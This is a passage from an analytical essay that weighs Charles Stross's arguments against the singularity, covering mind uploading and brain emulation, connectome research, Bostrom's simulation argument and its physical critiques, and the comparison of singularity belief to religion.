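- There is an immortal soul. The scanner copies only the connectome, the map of the brain's wiring, which is physical and mortal. So either the thing in the box is a soulless imitation, or the soul has somehow moved in with it and is now trapped there, away from its creator. Believers would call the first killing and the second blasphemy.
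- There is no immortal soul, and the connectome is what matters. In that case the upload really is the person, and everyone who has died and rotted has ceased to exist. Believers would find this very hard to accept, for their loved ones as well as themselves.

The dilemma undermines the claim it was meant to defend, because if believers can always say that the copy has no soul, a successful upload doesn't refute their belief. But Stross's prediction of a conflict requires only that many people find uploading intolerable, which is plausible under both options.

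Several religious readers told him that they didn't. One pointed out that Christian thinkers had long discussed intelligent beings without souls, including dwarfs and, to their discredit, the native peoples of the Americas. Another noted that some Christians believe in resurrection but not in an immortal soul. A third asked why a soul shouldn't follow the consciousness wherever it went. A sceptic replied by asking whether a soul shared by several copies would know what all of them were doing, and where it would go when somebody switched the computer off for the night.

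Stross's best answer was that only "a rather sophisticated mind" could reconcile uploading with belief in an immaterial soul, so theologians might manage it but their congregations might not.

Religious opposition doesn't usually stop a technology that people badly want, though. The Catholic Church condemned in vitro fertilisation in 1987 and still does, yet parents have had more than ten million children that way since 1978. One of Stross's readers made the same point about abortion, which is common though bitterly contested. Another expected the development of uploading to move to wherever the law allowed it.

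Psychologists have since studied how people judge mind uploading. For *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues ran four studies with a total of 952 participants. Participants read a short story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that take over from his neurons one by one and copy his brain into a computer, where he wakes up as his body falls lifeless. The researchers then asked how strongly participants condemned what he had done and compared the answers with their other attitudes.

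Fans of science fiction and people who were anxious about death approved of the scientist more. People who cared a lot about purity, or were easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned him more, which gives Stross some support, since concern with purity tends to go with religious conservatism. But people who strongly condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, although the scientist's body dies in the story. If they saw uploading as a way of killing people, as Stross predicted, they should have been less accepting. Questionnaires about a fictional scientist can't show how people would react to a real one, or whether moral disapproval would lead to war.

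### A diver among dolphins

Stross also doubts that a human mind would do well without a human body. Here he relies on Hans Moravec, who believed in uploading (he called it downloading). In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) pointed out that people in sensory deprivation tanks start to hallucinate after about twelve hours. An uploaded person would therefore need a simulated body and a simulated world to stay sane.

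This would be expensive. Moravec guessed that a human mind would fit into $10^{15}$ bits, and that a body and its surroundings would take a thousand times more. A machine intelligence that had never had a body would need neither. If the two had to compete for work in a world made of computers, paying for memory and processing time, the machine would handle data directly, while the uploaded person would have to see other programs as animals or demons and files as books or treasure chests. Moravec compared the uploaded person to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

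Stross also cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's biophilia hypothesis, which holds that people have an inborn attachment to other living things. He writes that we did not evolve as brains in vats and that our biophilia "will keep dragging us back to the real world", or to simulations that we can't tell from it. He suspects that the body and its interactions with its surroundings would be the hardest part of uploading, and that even if uploading worked, we might not be able to use it effectively.

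Stross quotes Moravec at length but reaches the opposite conclusion. Moravec expected uploaded people to give up their bodies gradually because they couldn't afford to keep them. They would start by simulating only the details they noticed. Later they would replace some of their mental processes with programs bought from the AIs, until nothing human was left. Stross thinks our attachment to the living world would prevent this.

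If uploads had to compete, Moravec's forecast seems more likely. Even if ninety-nine uploads in a hundred preferred a simulated meadow to a better interface, the remaining one would get more work done and could pay for more copies of itself. Biophilia also doesn't prevent people from living with little contact with nature. As Moravec observed, most people already spend more time indoors than outdoors.

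Moravec probably also overestimated the storage needed to simulate a body and its surroundings. He allotted $10^{24}$ bits to a city of a million people, a million times what he allotted to one person, as if everyone needed a private copy of the streets. Neighbours could share a street, and video games already save computation by drawing only what a player can see. An upload might remain less efficient than a purpose-built machine, but the gap needn't be close to a thousandfold.

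### What Naam thought a scan would miss

Naam's essay on uploading originally appeared at the back of his novel *Crux*. He starts with brain scanners. By his figures, the best ones that leave the patient alive can't make out anything smaller than about 10,000 neurons, or 10 million synapses (the connections across which neurons pass signals). He saw no sign that such scanners would be able to make out single synapses within a century.

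Scanners that destroy the brain capture much more detail. Naam's friend Kenneth Hayworth had built a machine that replaced the blood in a piece of brain with plastic, cut the hardened tissue into slices 30 nanometres thick, and photographed each slice with an electron microscope, clearly showing individual synapses. Naam wrote that the pictures were good enough to produce a wiring diagram of a particular person's brain, but that making one was "guaranteed to be fatal".

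The religious objection to uploading also has a secular version, which one of Stross's readers had heard from committed atheists. If the procedure kills you and starts a copy, you are dead, however delighted the copy may be. Moravec's method would avoid this sudden death by replacing the brain with electronic parts a little at a time, so that there is no moment when the person stops and a copy begins, but nobody knows how to make such parts.

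A perfect wiring diagram might not be enough anyway. Naam listed several things that the simulations of his day left out:

- Receptors are the molecules on a neuron to which chemical messengers such as serotonin attach. Painkillers, alcohol and antidepressants work through this chemistry. Naam asked whether a simulated person could get drunk on a virtual glass of wine.
- Glial cells were long regarded as mere support for neurons, but experiments suggest that they also affect thinking. (Naam says that they outnumber neurons. More recent counts put the two about level.)
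- Electric fields allow one neuron to influence a neighbour without any synapse between them, and the activity of the brain as a whole alters the field around each cell.

He also thought it suspicious that an amoeba, which is simpler than a human neuron, can hunt and remember where it found food, while a simulated neuron only adds up its inputs and fires.

Naam allowed that uploading might still be possible. Engineers can simulate a bridge accurately without simulating every molecule, and a brain simulation might likewise work despite all these omissions. But nobody would know until somebody tried, and he thought the first uploads might well have a mental illness or some subtler fault, so he preferred that someone else go first.

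### The cat that wasn't Blue Brain's

Naam cited IBM's "Blue Brain" project as evidence that people were seriously working on uploading. He wrote that it had used a supercomputer with 147,456 processors to simulate 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, roughly the size of a cat's brain, at about a six-hundredth of normal speed.

He seems to have mixed up two projects. TechRadar's *IBM's latest supercomputer is cleverer than a cat* gives almost exactly these numbers for a simulation that IBM researchers presented in November 2009. Their leader, Modha (2009), described it as part of SyNAPSE, a programme to design brain-like chips for DARPA, the American military research agency. Blue Brain was the neuroscientist Henry Markram's project in Lausanne. It also ran on an IBM Blue Gene machine, which probably explains the confusion.

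Markram called the IBM paper a "hoax" and a "scam" in an open letter, according to Scientific American. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him as saying that it was "no big deal" to simulate a billion interacting points. Modha himself warned that the simulated cat did not chase the simulated rat. His team had connected very simple neurons according to statistics from studies of mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, rather than by scanning a cat.

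The mix-up slightly affects Naam's argument. His complaint that the neurons were too simple applies to the IBM model but not to Blue Brain, which simulated far fewer neurons in much more detail, including their branches. He was also slightly unfair to IBM, whose simulated synapses included models of four types of channel found in the cortex and changed in strength with use, although antidepressants act on none of the four.

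His forecast for hardware doesn't depend on whose simulation it was. Assuming that computers speed up a hundredfold every ten years, he expected one that could simulate a human brain at full speed between 2035 and 2040. Modha had predicted 2019. His machine performed about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second and ran a model 4.5 percent the size of the human cortex at 1/83 of normal speed, so a full-sized model at full speed would need

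$$5 \times 10^{14} \times \frac{83}{0.045} \approx 9 \times 10^{17}$$

operations a second. The American supercomputer Frontier passed that figure in 2022. If the slowdown was nearer to the 600 that Naam quotes, the requirement is about seven times higher. Even so, his dates look more likely to be too late than too early.

Adding detail to the neurons wouldn't change this much. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million operations a second, depending on whether the model treats it as a single point or divides it into five compartments. The difference is a factor of about 13, or less than six years of progress at Naam's rate. They consider memory and the speed of data exchange between chips tighter limits than processing power. They also report that large clusters of graphics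 chips have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though these were hardware tests that used simplified neurons and did not reproduce any individual's wiring.

### How far the maps have got

One of Stross's readers thought in 2011 that scanning a brain was about as hard as travelling faster than light. It has turned out to be easier than that, at least for small brains. The report by Zanichelli and colleagues covers five species:

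| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to the synapse | Most neurons recorded at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | about 300 | complete, in about ten animals | about half |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain photographed, corrections unfinished | about 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete female brain (2024), complete male brain and nerve cord (2025) | tens of thousands |
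| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex (2025), with about 120,000 neurons | about 1 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 neurons | small samples, in patients |

The last column matters because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly or how quickly each neuron responds. Researchers have to measure that in a living animal, and no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The recordings that come closest are also slow. In zebrafish they take about one reading a second, so they miss individual signals.

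The fruit fly provides the best evidence so far that wiring can predict behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the brain emulation report, and his colleagues turned the map of the female fly's brain into a simulation in which every neuron followed the same simple rule. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the signal reached the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model also identified neurons involved in grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of its predictions.

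That is impressive for a model that leaves out nearly everything on Naam's list. The model predicts which neurons respond to a given stimulus, but a fly's behaviour also depends on the state it is in. Hungry flies seek out cooler places and well-fed flies warmer ones. Isolated flies become more aggressive. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. Shiu's simulated fly had no neural activity until someone stimulated it, and it didn't get hungry or learn. An upload would have to reproduce a person's moods, memories and habits to count as that person.

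In the mouse project, by contrast, researchers recorded tens of thousands of neurons while the mouse watched videos, before they sliced the tissue. They then trained a neural network on recordings like these, and it could predict how neurons would respond to videos it hadn't seen. The network learned this from the neurons' activity rather than their wiring. The mapped cube is about 0.2 percent of the brain, and many of its neurons receive signals from outside it, so the map alone can't predict when they will fire. In the human sample, researchers had fully corrected only 104 neurons.

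The roundworm, which Chiang also used as an example, ought to be the easiest case. Its wiring diagram dates from 1986, and models can now make a simulated worm crawl and steer in a realistic zigzag. But they still can't reproduce all of the worm's behavior, which includes learning to avoid a smell. In a 2023 experiment that helps explain why, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and watched how others responded, for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often didn't go where the wiring suggested, because some of them travel as chemicals outside the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 such chemical messengers.

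This supports Naam's worry about receptors, as well as a comparison Stross appears to have made in his comments between the connectome and the genome. The physical folding of DNA helps determine which genes are active, and he expected the brain to have similar "gotchas". Glial cells remain an open question. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy needs, and they recommend finding out in worms, fish and flies before attempting a mammal.

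They also distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them for the same internal reasons. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Relatives may find it hard to tell the two apart, and the imitation is far cheaper.

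On the evidence so far, Stross was wrong to expect the body to be the hardest part of uploading. Simulated bodies for worms and fish already exist, and a robot fish controlled by a model of zebrafish vision can hold its position in a current. Finding out what the neurons do has been much harder than simulating a body.

Cost is the other obstacle. Adjusted for inflation, the price of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price has halved about once every five years, and at that rate it would take around seventy more years for the cost of a human brain to fall to $1 billion. This estimate is rough, because human neurons are bigger and more tangled than a fish larva's and so more expensive to map, but the newest AI methods have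 cut some of the main tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. Naam's supercomputer will probably be ready long before anyone has mapped a human brain to run on it.

### Hanson's emulated workers

Stross treats uploading mostly as a way to avoid dying. Robin Hanson was more interested in uploads as employees. He sketched the idea in a 1994 article, *If Uploads Come First*, and developed it at length in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which an "em" is an emulated person.

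Hanson argues that an em could do any desk job its original could, and that making another one would cost only the hardware to run it. Employers would therefore make many copies of the few hundred most productive people, and this supply of workers would push wages down to about the cost of the computers they run on. Because factories can make computers much faster than parents can raise children, human population growth would no longer limit economic growth. Hanson estimated that the economy might double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year.

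If Hanson is right, Stross's objections do little to prevent a singularity. A few hundred volunteers are enough, even if billions of believers refuse to take part, and one permissive country could supply the whole world with ems. It also matters little if ems miss their bodies, because Hanson expected them to live and work in comfortable virtual surroundings that cost little compared with running their brains. Stross's earlier argument that nobody wants a machine with motives of its own also fails, because an employer who hires an em gets human motives along with human ability, and can choose to copy people who enjoy the work.

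Nobody in this story needs to become more intelligent, so Chiang's and Naam's doubts about self-improvement don't apply to it either. It resembles Hertling's civilisation of copied AIs, with people in place of the programs.

The weak point is Hanson's assumption that brain emulations (ems) would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. He thought those other kinds were progressing so slowly that they might need two to four centuries to reach human level. Since then, language models, which don't require brain scans, have taken over much of the work that was supposed to make ems valuable. Money has also gone into data centres, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

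People might still want brain emulations for other reasons. Some researchers hope that a machine built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values, and people who want to outlive their bodies would want uploading even if other forms of AI existed. AI may help them, since neural networks already do most of the tracing in a modern connectome. But uploading would then depend on machine intelligence instead of being a way to reach it.

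## Stross on the simulation argument

If a person's mind can run on a computer after a brain scan, a computer could presumably also run people who never had a body. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument starts from that possibility. Stross discussed it in two short paragraphs of the 2011 essay that CodeProject reproduces, and he didn't claim to refute it. He suspected that nobody able to simulate their ancestors would bother with "any ancestors as primitive as us". He asked whether it would be genocide to simulate a world whose conscious inhabitants commit genocide. He also complained that the idea seems unfalsifiable, "at least by the inmates (us)".

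### Counting simulated people

Bostrom's 2003 paper compares the number of people inside simulations with the number outside. Suppose that a fraction $f_P$ of civilisations like ours reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have enough computing power to simulate their own past. A fraction $f_I$ of those are interested in doing so, and each interested civilisation runs $N$ simulations on average. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, then for every person outside a simulation there are

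$$x = f_P \times f_I \times N$$

people inside one, and the simulated share of everybody is

$$\frac{x}{x+1}.$$

Bostrom expected $N$ to be enormous. He estimated that all human thought to date took at most about $10^{36}$ operations. He guessed that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform $10^{42}$ operations a second, enough to run through humanity's mental history a million times each second.

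With $N$ that large, the formula implies Bostrom's three alternatives: $f_P$ is close to zero, $f_I$ is close to zero, or the simulated share is close to 1. He then adds a rule about belief. If 91 percent of people like you live in simulations, and you have no evidence about which group you belong to, you should be 91 percent confident that you live in one.

Bostrom thought it sensible, given how little anyone knows, to divide one's belief roughly equally among the three alternatives rather than conclude that we live in a simulation.

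### How rare the interest has to be

Both of Stross's doubts about the simulators are reasons to think that $f_I$ is small. If advanced beings find us boring, or think it wrong to recreate our atrocities, few of them will run ancestor simulations. This is Bostrom's second alternative, so Stross was choosing one of the options Bostrom offered. Bostrom had discussed both reasons in 2003.

The numbers show how much this choice demands. Suppose that 1 percent of civilisations reach the posthuman stage and that each interested one runs a million simulations:

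| Interested civilisations | $x$ | Simulated share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |

With these assumptions, we would probably be living in a simulation even if 99.9 percent of posthuman civilisations shared Stross's lack of interest. A million simulations is also a low figure by Bostrom's reckoning, since his planetary computer could run that many in a second. If each interested civilisation used one such computer for a day, interest would have to be as rare as about one posthuman civilisation in 86 billion for the simulated share to fall to 1 percent.

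A civilisation counts as interested if even a few of its members have the wish and the means. Stross's reader Simon made the same objection about AI, arguing that somebody will build it because it sounds cool. Boredom seems a particularly unreliable barrier because tastes vary. Some people today spend their careers studying beetles, and archaeologists study the Stone Age even though its inhabitants couldn't read.

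Morality could do more to prevent ancestor simulations, because a law can stop people who want to run them. But Bostrom pointed out that advanced civilisations would have to agree that the simulations are wrong and be able to enforce a ban. He wasn't sure they would agree, since most of us are glad that the human race exists despite its history. In a later essay, *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005), he asked how the makers of a simulated world could justify deceiving its inhabitants and exposing them to cruelty, disease and war.

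Stross's moral question also supports an argument he didn't make. Our world contains genocide. If scrupulous simulators usually left atrocities out, few simulated worlds would be like ours, however many pleasant ones there were. Suppose that only one simulation in a thousand includes atrocities, while every unsimulated history does. For people in worlds with atrocities, $x$ then falls from 10 to 0.01, and the simulated share falls from 91 percent to 1 percent. Human history would be modest evidence that our world isn't simulated, but only if most simulators have scruples.

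Being fairly sure that Stross is right isn't enough to dismiss the idea that we live in a simulation. Someone who is 90 percent confident that only one civilisation in ten million is interested in running simulations, and otherwise accepts a figure of one in a thousand, should put the chance of living in a simulation at about 9 percent. Most of that 9 percent comes from the 10 percent chance that Stross is wrong.

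Stross might have done better to attack $f_P$. Bostrom's first alternative includes civilisations that survive but never develop the technology, as well as those that die out. If uploading is much harder than enthusiasts think, or if religious wars prevent it, few civilisations may ever be able to run a conscious mind on a computer. Stross's doubts about uploading therefore bear more on Bostrom's argument than his remark about primitive ancestors does.

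### Whether the inmates could find out

Stross was right that the inhabitants of a simulation could never rule out that they were in one. Anyone able to simulate a world can also simulate the results of any test its physicists run for signs of a computer. The inhabitants might still be able to confirm that they were in a simulation, for instance if its makers announced themselves. Stross allowed for one such case, in which the makers had provided an afterlife.

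This is a good reason to keep the hypothesis out of physics textbooks. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, which rests on claims about what civilisations can and will do, because people can collect evidence about those claims. For example, if our descendants start running ancestor simulations, it will be very hard to keep believing that almost no civilisations do.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) proposes an experiment that would amount to measuring $f_I$. Scientists who completely understood the laws of physics would simulate a universe many times, see whether intelligent life arose, and see whether that life wanted to simulate universes of its own. If it didn't, they could take this as an argument that we aren't in a simulation. If no life arose, they could put some in. The paper concedes that the results would be inconclusive. Awkwardly, scientists who filled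 many simulated universes with intelligent life would also be doing exactly what Stross thought advanced beings wouldn't care to do.

Others look for signs of a simulation in known physics. The University of Portsmouth's *How to test if we're living in a computer simulation* suggests that the world is "pixelated", with smallest units of energy, length and time, and that the speed of light resembles a limit on processing power. This is weak evidence. Standard quantum mechanics treats space and time as continuous, and nobody has measured a smallest length. Nobody predicted the speed of light from the idea of a simulation either, and a universe without a speed limit could just as easily have been taken as a sign of a powerful processor.

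Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, made an actual prediction, though only about one kind of simulation. Physicists calculate the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. In 2012 their simulated boxes were only a few femtometres across (a femtometre is $10^{-15}$ metres). The cost of such a calculation grows roughly as

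$$\frac{L^5}{b^6},$$

where $L$ is the width of the box and $b$ is the distance between points. Going from the largest of those boxes to one a metre wide, with the same spacing, would therefore cost about $10^{71}$ times as much. That is some 236 doublings, or about 350 years if computing power doubles every eighteen months. The physicists noted that a technological singularity could alter this trend unpredictably.

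They then assumed that whoever made our universe had used a crude early version of the same method, on a cubic grid. A grid can't carry waves much shorter than its spacing, and since more energetic particles have shorter waves, the spacing sets a maximum energy. Cosmic rays reach energies of around $10^{11}$ GeV, so the spacing can be no more than about $10^{-12}$ femtometres. Moving along an edge of a cubic grid is also different from moving along a diagonal, so if the spacing were close to this limit, the most energetic cosmic rays would come unevenly from different parts of the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

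But ordinary physics also removes the most energetic particles. Protons above about $5 \times 10^{19}$ electronvolts ($5 \times 10^{10}$ GeV) lose energy in collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang. If the grid is much finer than the limit, these collisions remove the particles that would have revealed it. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, still lists an energy cutoff that varies with direction as something to look for.

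A less direct test used the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In 2012 its measured magnetism differed from the predicted value by 3.6 standard deviations, and a coarse grid could have produced the difference. But the same grid would have conflicted with measurements of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Beane and colleagues estimated that those measurements required a grid about ten times finer. The muon discrepancy mostly disappeared after other physicists revised the prediction with the help of grid calculations.

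Programmers already know how to correct many of the errors a grid causes, so Beane and colleagues thought that only the very earliest universe simulations were likely to lack such corrections. A search that finds nothing would rule out uncorrected simulations but be little evidence against corrected ones. They argued that any simulator with finite resources has to leave some space between grid points, so discovery remains possible in principle. Even a sky that looked different in different directions wouldn't prove that we live in a simulation, since a background field pointing in one direction could also make the laws of physics depend on direction.

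### Rucker and the price of a blade of grass

A simulation might also be impossible because it would require too much computing power. Rudy Rucker, a science fiction writer who taught computer science, made a version of this argument three years before Stross's essay. In *Fundamental Limits to Virtual Reality, Part 1*, Rucker (2008) was attacking a different idea, that people might one day grind the Earth into computer chips and live in a perfect virtual copy, which he called "Vearth". He said nature's computations have no shortcuts, so fully simulating a group of particles for some length of time takes "about the same number of particles for about the same length of time".

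Rucker's claim that a computer needs at least as much matter as the world it simulates applies only to full simulations, though people sometimes read it more broadly. He agreed that a smaller computer could run a simplified world, with repeating backgrounds and fake wood grain, but he thought it would be tacky. He added that if you did use an Earth's worth of matter to simulate every blade of grass exactly, you might as well have left the grass alone.

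This is a good objection to grinding up the Earth, but Bostrom's simulators can leave out detail. Their simulated people need to have experiences like ours, which doesn't require every atom in a rock to be in the right place. Vidar Hokstad, one of Rucker's readers, similarly argued that because nobody can predict how the atoms in a large object are arranged, the computer can choose an arrangement at random when someone in the simulation looks through an electron microscope. In *Fundamental Limits to Virtual Reality, Part 2*, Rucker called this "an interesting move" but suggested that the details might not be random. Another reader proposed rendering only what somebody observes. Rucker replied that consciousness is probably universal, "so that everything is being filled in", but anyone who doubts that rocks are conscious can reject this answer.

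Rucker had a better answer to a reader who wanted to simulate only the outer 100 kilometres of the Earth. That would leave out about 95 percent of the planet's volume, but Rucker pointed out that it would reduce the work only by a fixed factor of about 20, and he thought a feasible Vearth needed a far larger reduction.

Rucker later reposted the essay as *Realtiy is NOT a Simulation* (the misspelling is in the original), this time to argue against the claim that we already live in a simulation. In 2008 he had called the idea of a perfect virtual Earth "factually incorrect", and in the repost he called it impossible even in principle. His argument was the same, so it still doesn't rule out a simulation that is only good enough to fool its inhabitants.

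The physicist David Wolpert has used computability theory, the study of what computers can calculate at all, to examine whether such a simulation is possible in principle. He argues that a universe could mathematically contain a computer that simulates the whole of that universe, including the computer itself. His argument doesn't address whether anyone could obtain enough memory and energy to run one.

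### Vazza's energy bill

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza tried to work out that cost. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, started from a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius $R$ containing energy $E$, the maximum in bits is

$$I = \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2},$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$ and $c$ is the speed of light. Erasing one bit at temperature $T$ takes at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza generously assumed a computer as cold as empty space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

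| What the computer simulates | Bits | Energy to store them once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The visible universe in full detail | $3.5 \times 10^{124}$ | $9 \times 10^{101}$ joules, about $3 \times 10^{30}$ times what the universe contains |
| The Earth in full detail | $9.8 \times 10^{74}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{52}$ joules, about what you would get by converting a whole star cluster into energy |
| The Earth in low detail | $1.65 \times 10^{51}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{28}$ joules, about two minutes of the Sun's output |

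An advanced civilisation could apparently supply the resources in the last row, but Vazza calculated that even a black hole working as the fastest computer physics allows would need a geologically long time to simulate one second. He set the simulation's level of detail by the most energetic neutrinos that detectors have recorded passing through the Earth, since a coarser simulation couldn't reproduce them. Light takes about $4 \times 10^{-32}$ seconds to cross the smallest distance simulated, and the computer has to update the whole planet that often. Quantum computers wouldn't help, because his limits already assume the best possible machine.

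The calculation is a serious obstacle to simulating a planet this way, but the simulations Bostrom describes need much less computation. If every bit needs one operation per update, one second of Vazza's low-detail Earth takes about $4 \times 10^{82}$ operations, while Bostrom estimated that simulating all the human thought in history would take at most $10^{36}$. Simulating people's surroundings would add to that, but he expected the computer to fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked.

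The disagreement is about whether a simulator has to compute a neutrino's path through the Earth or only make the detector show a plausible result. Vazza allowed in a footnote that the simulator could use a modest amount of extra computing to produce fake data for astronomers. This weakens his case, because a simulator that can fake astronomical data can presumably fake a neutrino detection too.

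Vazza did respond to the idea of a simulation that needs less computation. In the conclusion of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, he accepts that simulating one person's brain, with everything else as a hallucination, would face no obvious physical limit. But when many people share a world and run experiments in it, their results have to agree, and he thinks this would soon require a detailed model of the planet. His argument has some merit, because a simulator that invents details as it goes must keep them consistent with everything anyone might later check. Still, keeping scientific records consistent sounds vastly easier than updating every point inside the Earth $10^{31}$ times a second, and Vazza didn't estimate how much computation that consistency would take.

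Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on the paper in the same journal. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post announcing the commentary, calls Vazza's work technically impressive but says it doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise.

Vazza also considered simulators whose universe has different physics. He varied six physical constants at random over 20 orders of magnitude and found many combinations that would make the low-detail Earth feasible. If the outside universe had entirely different laws, he thought, we could no more work them out than the characters in *Pac-Man* could discover gravity. Here he agrees with Stross that the hypothesis can't be tested. Exotic physics does little to support Bostrom's argument, though, because that argument is about civilisations simulating their own past, and they would presumably give their simulated ancestors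 their own physics.

### If it were true

Stross thought that if we are living in a simulation, we might never perceive the "true" reality underneath, but that the gap between the two might not exist. The philosopher David Chalmers defends something close to the second view. According to BBC Science Focus' *Your reality really could be a simulation, say experts. Here’s why*, he argues that the circuits and data in the computer are real, so a simulated life is as authentic as any other. A simulated table would be a real table made of data, much as ordinary tables turned out to be made mostly of empty space.

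Chalmers's view removes much of the horror of the idea, but not all. A simulated person's friends may be real, but someone outside the simulation may still be able to switch them off. This is hard to plan for because nobody knows what would make the simulators more or less likely to do it. Bostrom thought people who took the third alternative seriously should mostly carry on as before. Stross reached the same practical conclusion when he wrote that the idea offers few reference points for building a good life.

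### Why better AI changes little

Progress in AI since 2011 has greatly weakened some of Stross's other arguments, but it barely affects this one. Bostrom's argument requires conscious simulated people, and a model that solves research problems in mathematics may or may not be conscious. The speed of progress doesn't matter either, since Bostrom's argument applies equally to a civilisation that takes ten thousand years to build enough computers and one that takes ten.

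More computing power would make little difference, because Bostrom already assumed an enormous amount. In the example with $x = 10$, running a thousand times as many simulations raises the simulated share from 91 percent to 99.99 percent. Advanced AI could raise or lower $f_P$, since it might help a civilisation reach the posthuman stage or destroy it first.

AI research offers a little evidence about whether civilisations would want to simulate people. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google put 25 characters controlled by a language model into a small simulated town, where the characters gossiped and organised a Valentine's Day party. Few people think the characters were conscious, but the experiment suggests that humans, at least, are interested in simulating people, including fairly ordinary ones.

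The philosopher Jesse Prinz found a closer connection in Chalmers's argument that superhuman AI is inevitable unless something specific prevents it. Under the heading "Are We Living in a Simulation?", Prinz (2013) objected that this argument "seems to prove too much". People who are confident that civilisations like ours create superhuman minds can't easily accept Bostrom's first alternative, so they have to choose between near-universal disinterest in running simulations and living in one. Stross can accept the first alternative more easily because he doubts that such minds will be built.

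## The charge that the singularity is a religion

Sterling and Stross both thought that beliefs about the singularity looked like religion. Uploading offers life after death, and the simulation argument gives the world a maker. Sterling mostly used the resemblance to tease believers, but Stross eventually gave it as a reason to rule out the singularity.

### Sterling's five reactions

In his 2004 talk, Sterling called the singularity an "end-of-history notion" and said that, like most of them, it was showing its age. He sorted people by how they react to it:

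1. Most people don't know about it and don't care.
2. "Superbian" transhumanists expect to become superhuman. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death, and *superbia* is Latin for pride.)
3. Passive believers wait for the event to carry them off. Sterling called this the "Rapture of the Nerds", after the belief of many evangelical Protestants that Christ will take the faithful up to heaven in the last days.
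4. Frightened believers expect an apocalypse. Sterling thought this group was shrinking, because its members were too fashionable to stay scared of the same apocalypse for long.
5. The resistance around Bill Joy favours giving up selected technologies.

The joke about the Rapture had a serious complaint behind it. Sterling said that people who trust a smooth curve on a graph see no need to persuade voters, raise money or win over the press, because they think the future will arrive anyway. This may have been fair to the enthusiasts of 2004, but it poorly describes the people now building AI, who raise enormous sums from investors.

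Sterling also explained the idea's appeal without invoking religion. He said it flatters clever people by implying that their intelligence already makes them partly godlike.

### Stross and the Moscow librarian

A week or so after his "Three Arguments" essay in June 2011, Stross wrote a post about Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. Fyodorov believed that humanity was on its way to perfection and that death was the clearest sign that it hadn't arrived. In an extract published by Boing Boing (2011), Stross explains that Fyodorov wanted people to unite against death as a common enemy and defeat it by making everybody immortal and resurrecting all the dead. Since the Earth would then be overcrowded, people would have to settle the oceans and space. Besides fearing death, Fyodorov was appalled by how little people love one another, according to a passage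 from the post quoted in Futurismic's *Singularity linkage*.

Stross called Fyodorov's writings one of the "taproots" of extropian thought. He ended by leaving readers to decide whether transhumanism was a secular theory or a bizarre offshoot of Russian Orthodoxy, and whether the answer should affect "our evaluation of its validity".

The historical claim is uncertain. Fyodorov taught Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight, but it is harder to show that either man influenced the American extropians of the late 1980s. A reviewer in The New Atlantis, though critical of transhumanism, was more cautious than Stross about any real influence. The reviewer found similar parallels in *Against Nature*, an 1884 French novel whose hero thinks that nature is outdated and that artifice should replace it, but doubted that any leading transhumanist had got ideas from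 the book. Genovese, however, argues that Fyodorov's ideas motivate much of today's technological capitalism.

The resemblance alone doesn't prove influence, because two people could easily reach the same idea independently. Anyone who wants everybody to live forever must soon ask where they will all fit, and space is an obvious answer.

Fyodorov also expected people to do the work themselves. Even if Stross is right about the lineage, it accounts for the ideas of immortality and space travel, but not for Good's claim that a machine could design a better machine.

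### The argument of 2017

Stross was less tentative in Leipzig six years later. He spent about three minutes of his talk ruling out the singularity, and the transcript shows Stross reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Transhumanists are mostly outspoken atheists, but they can't quite escape the Christian history of the civilisation they live in.
2. Their story about AI depends in several places on the words "and then a miracle happens".
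3. It has its own versions of particular Christian doctrines, including original sin, Satan and hell.
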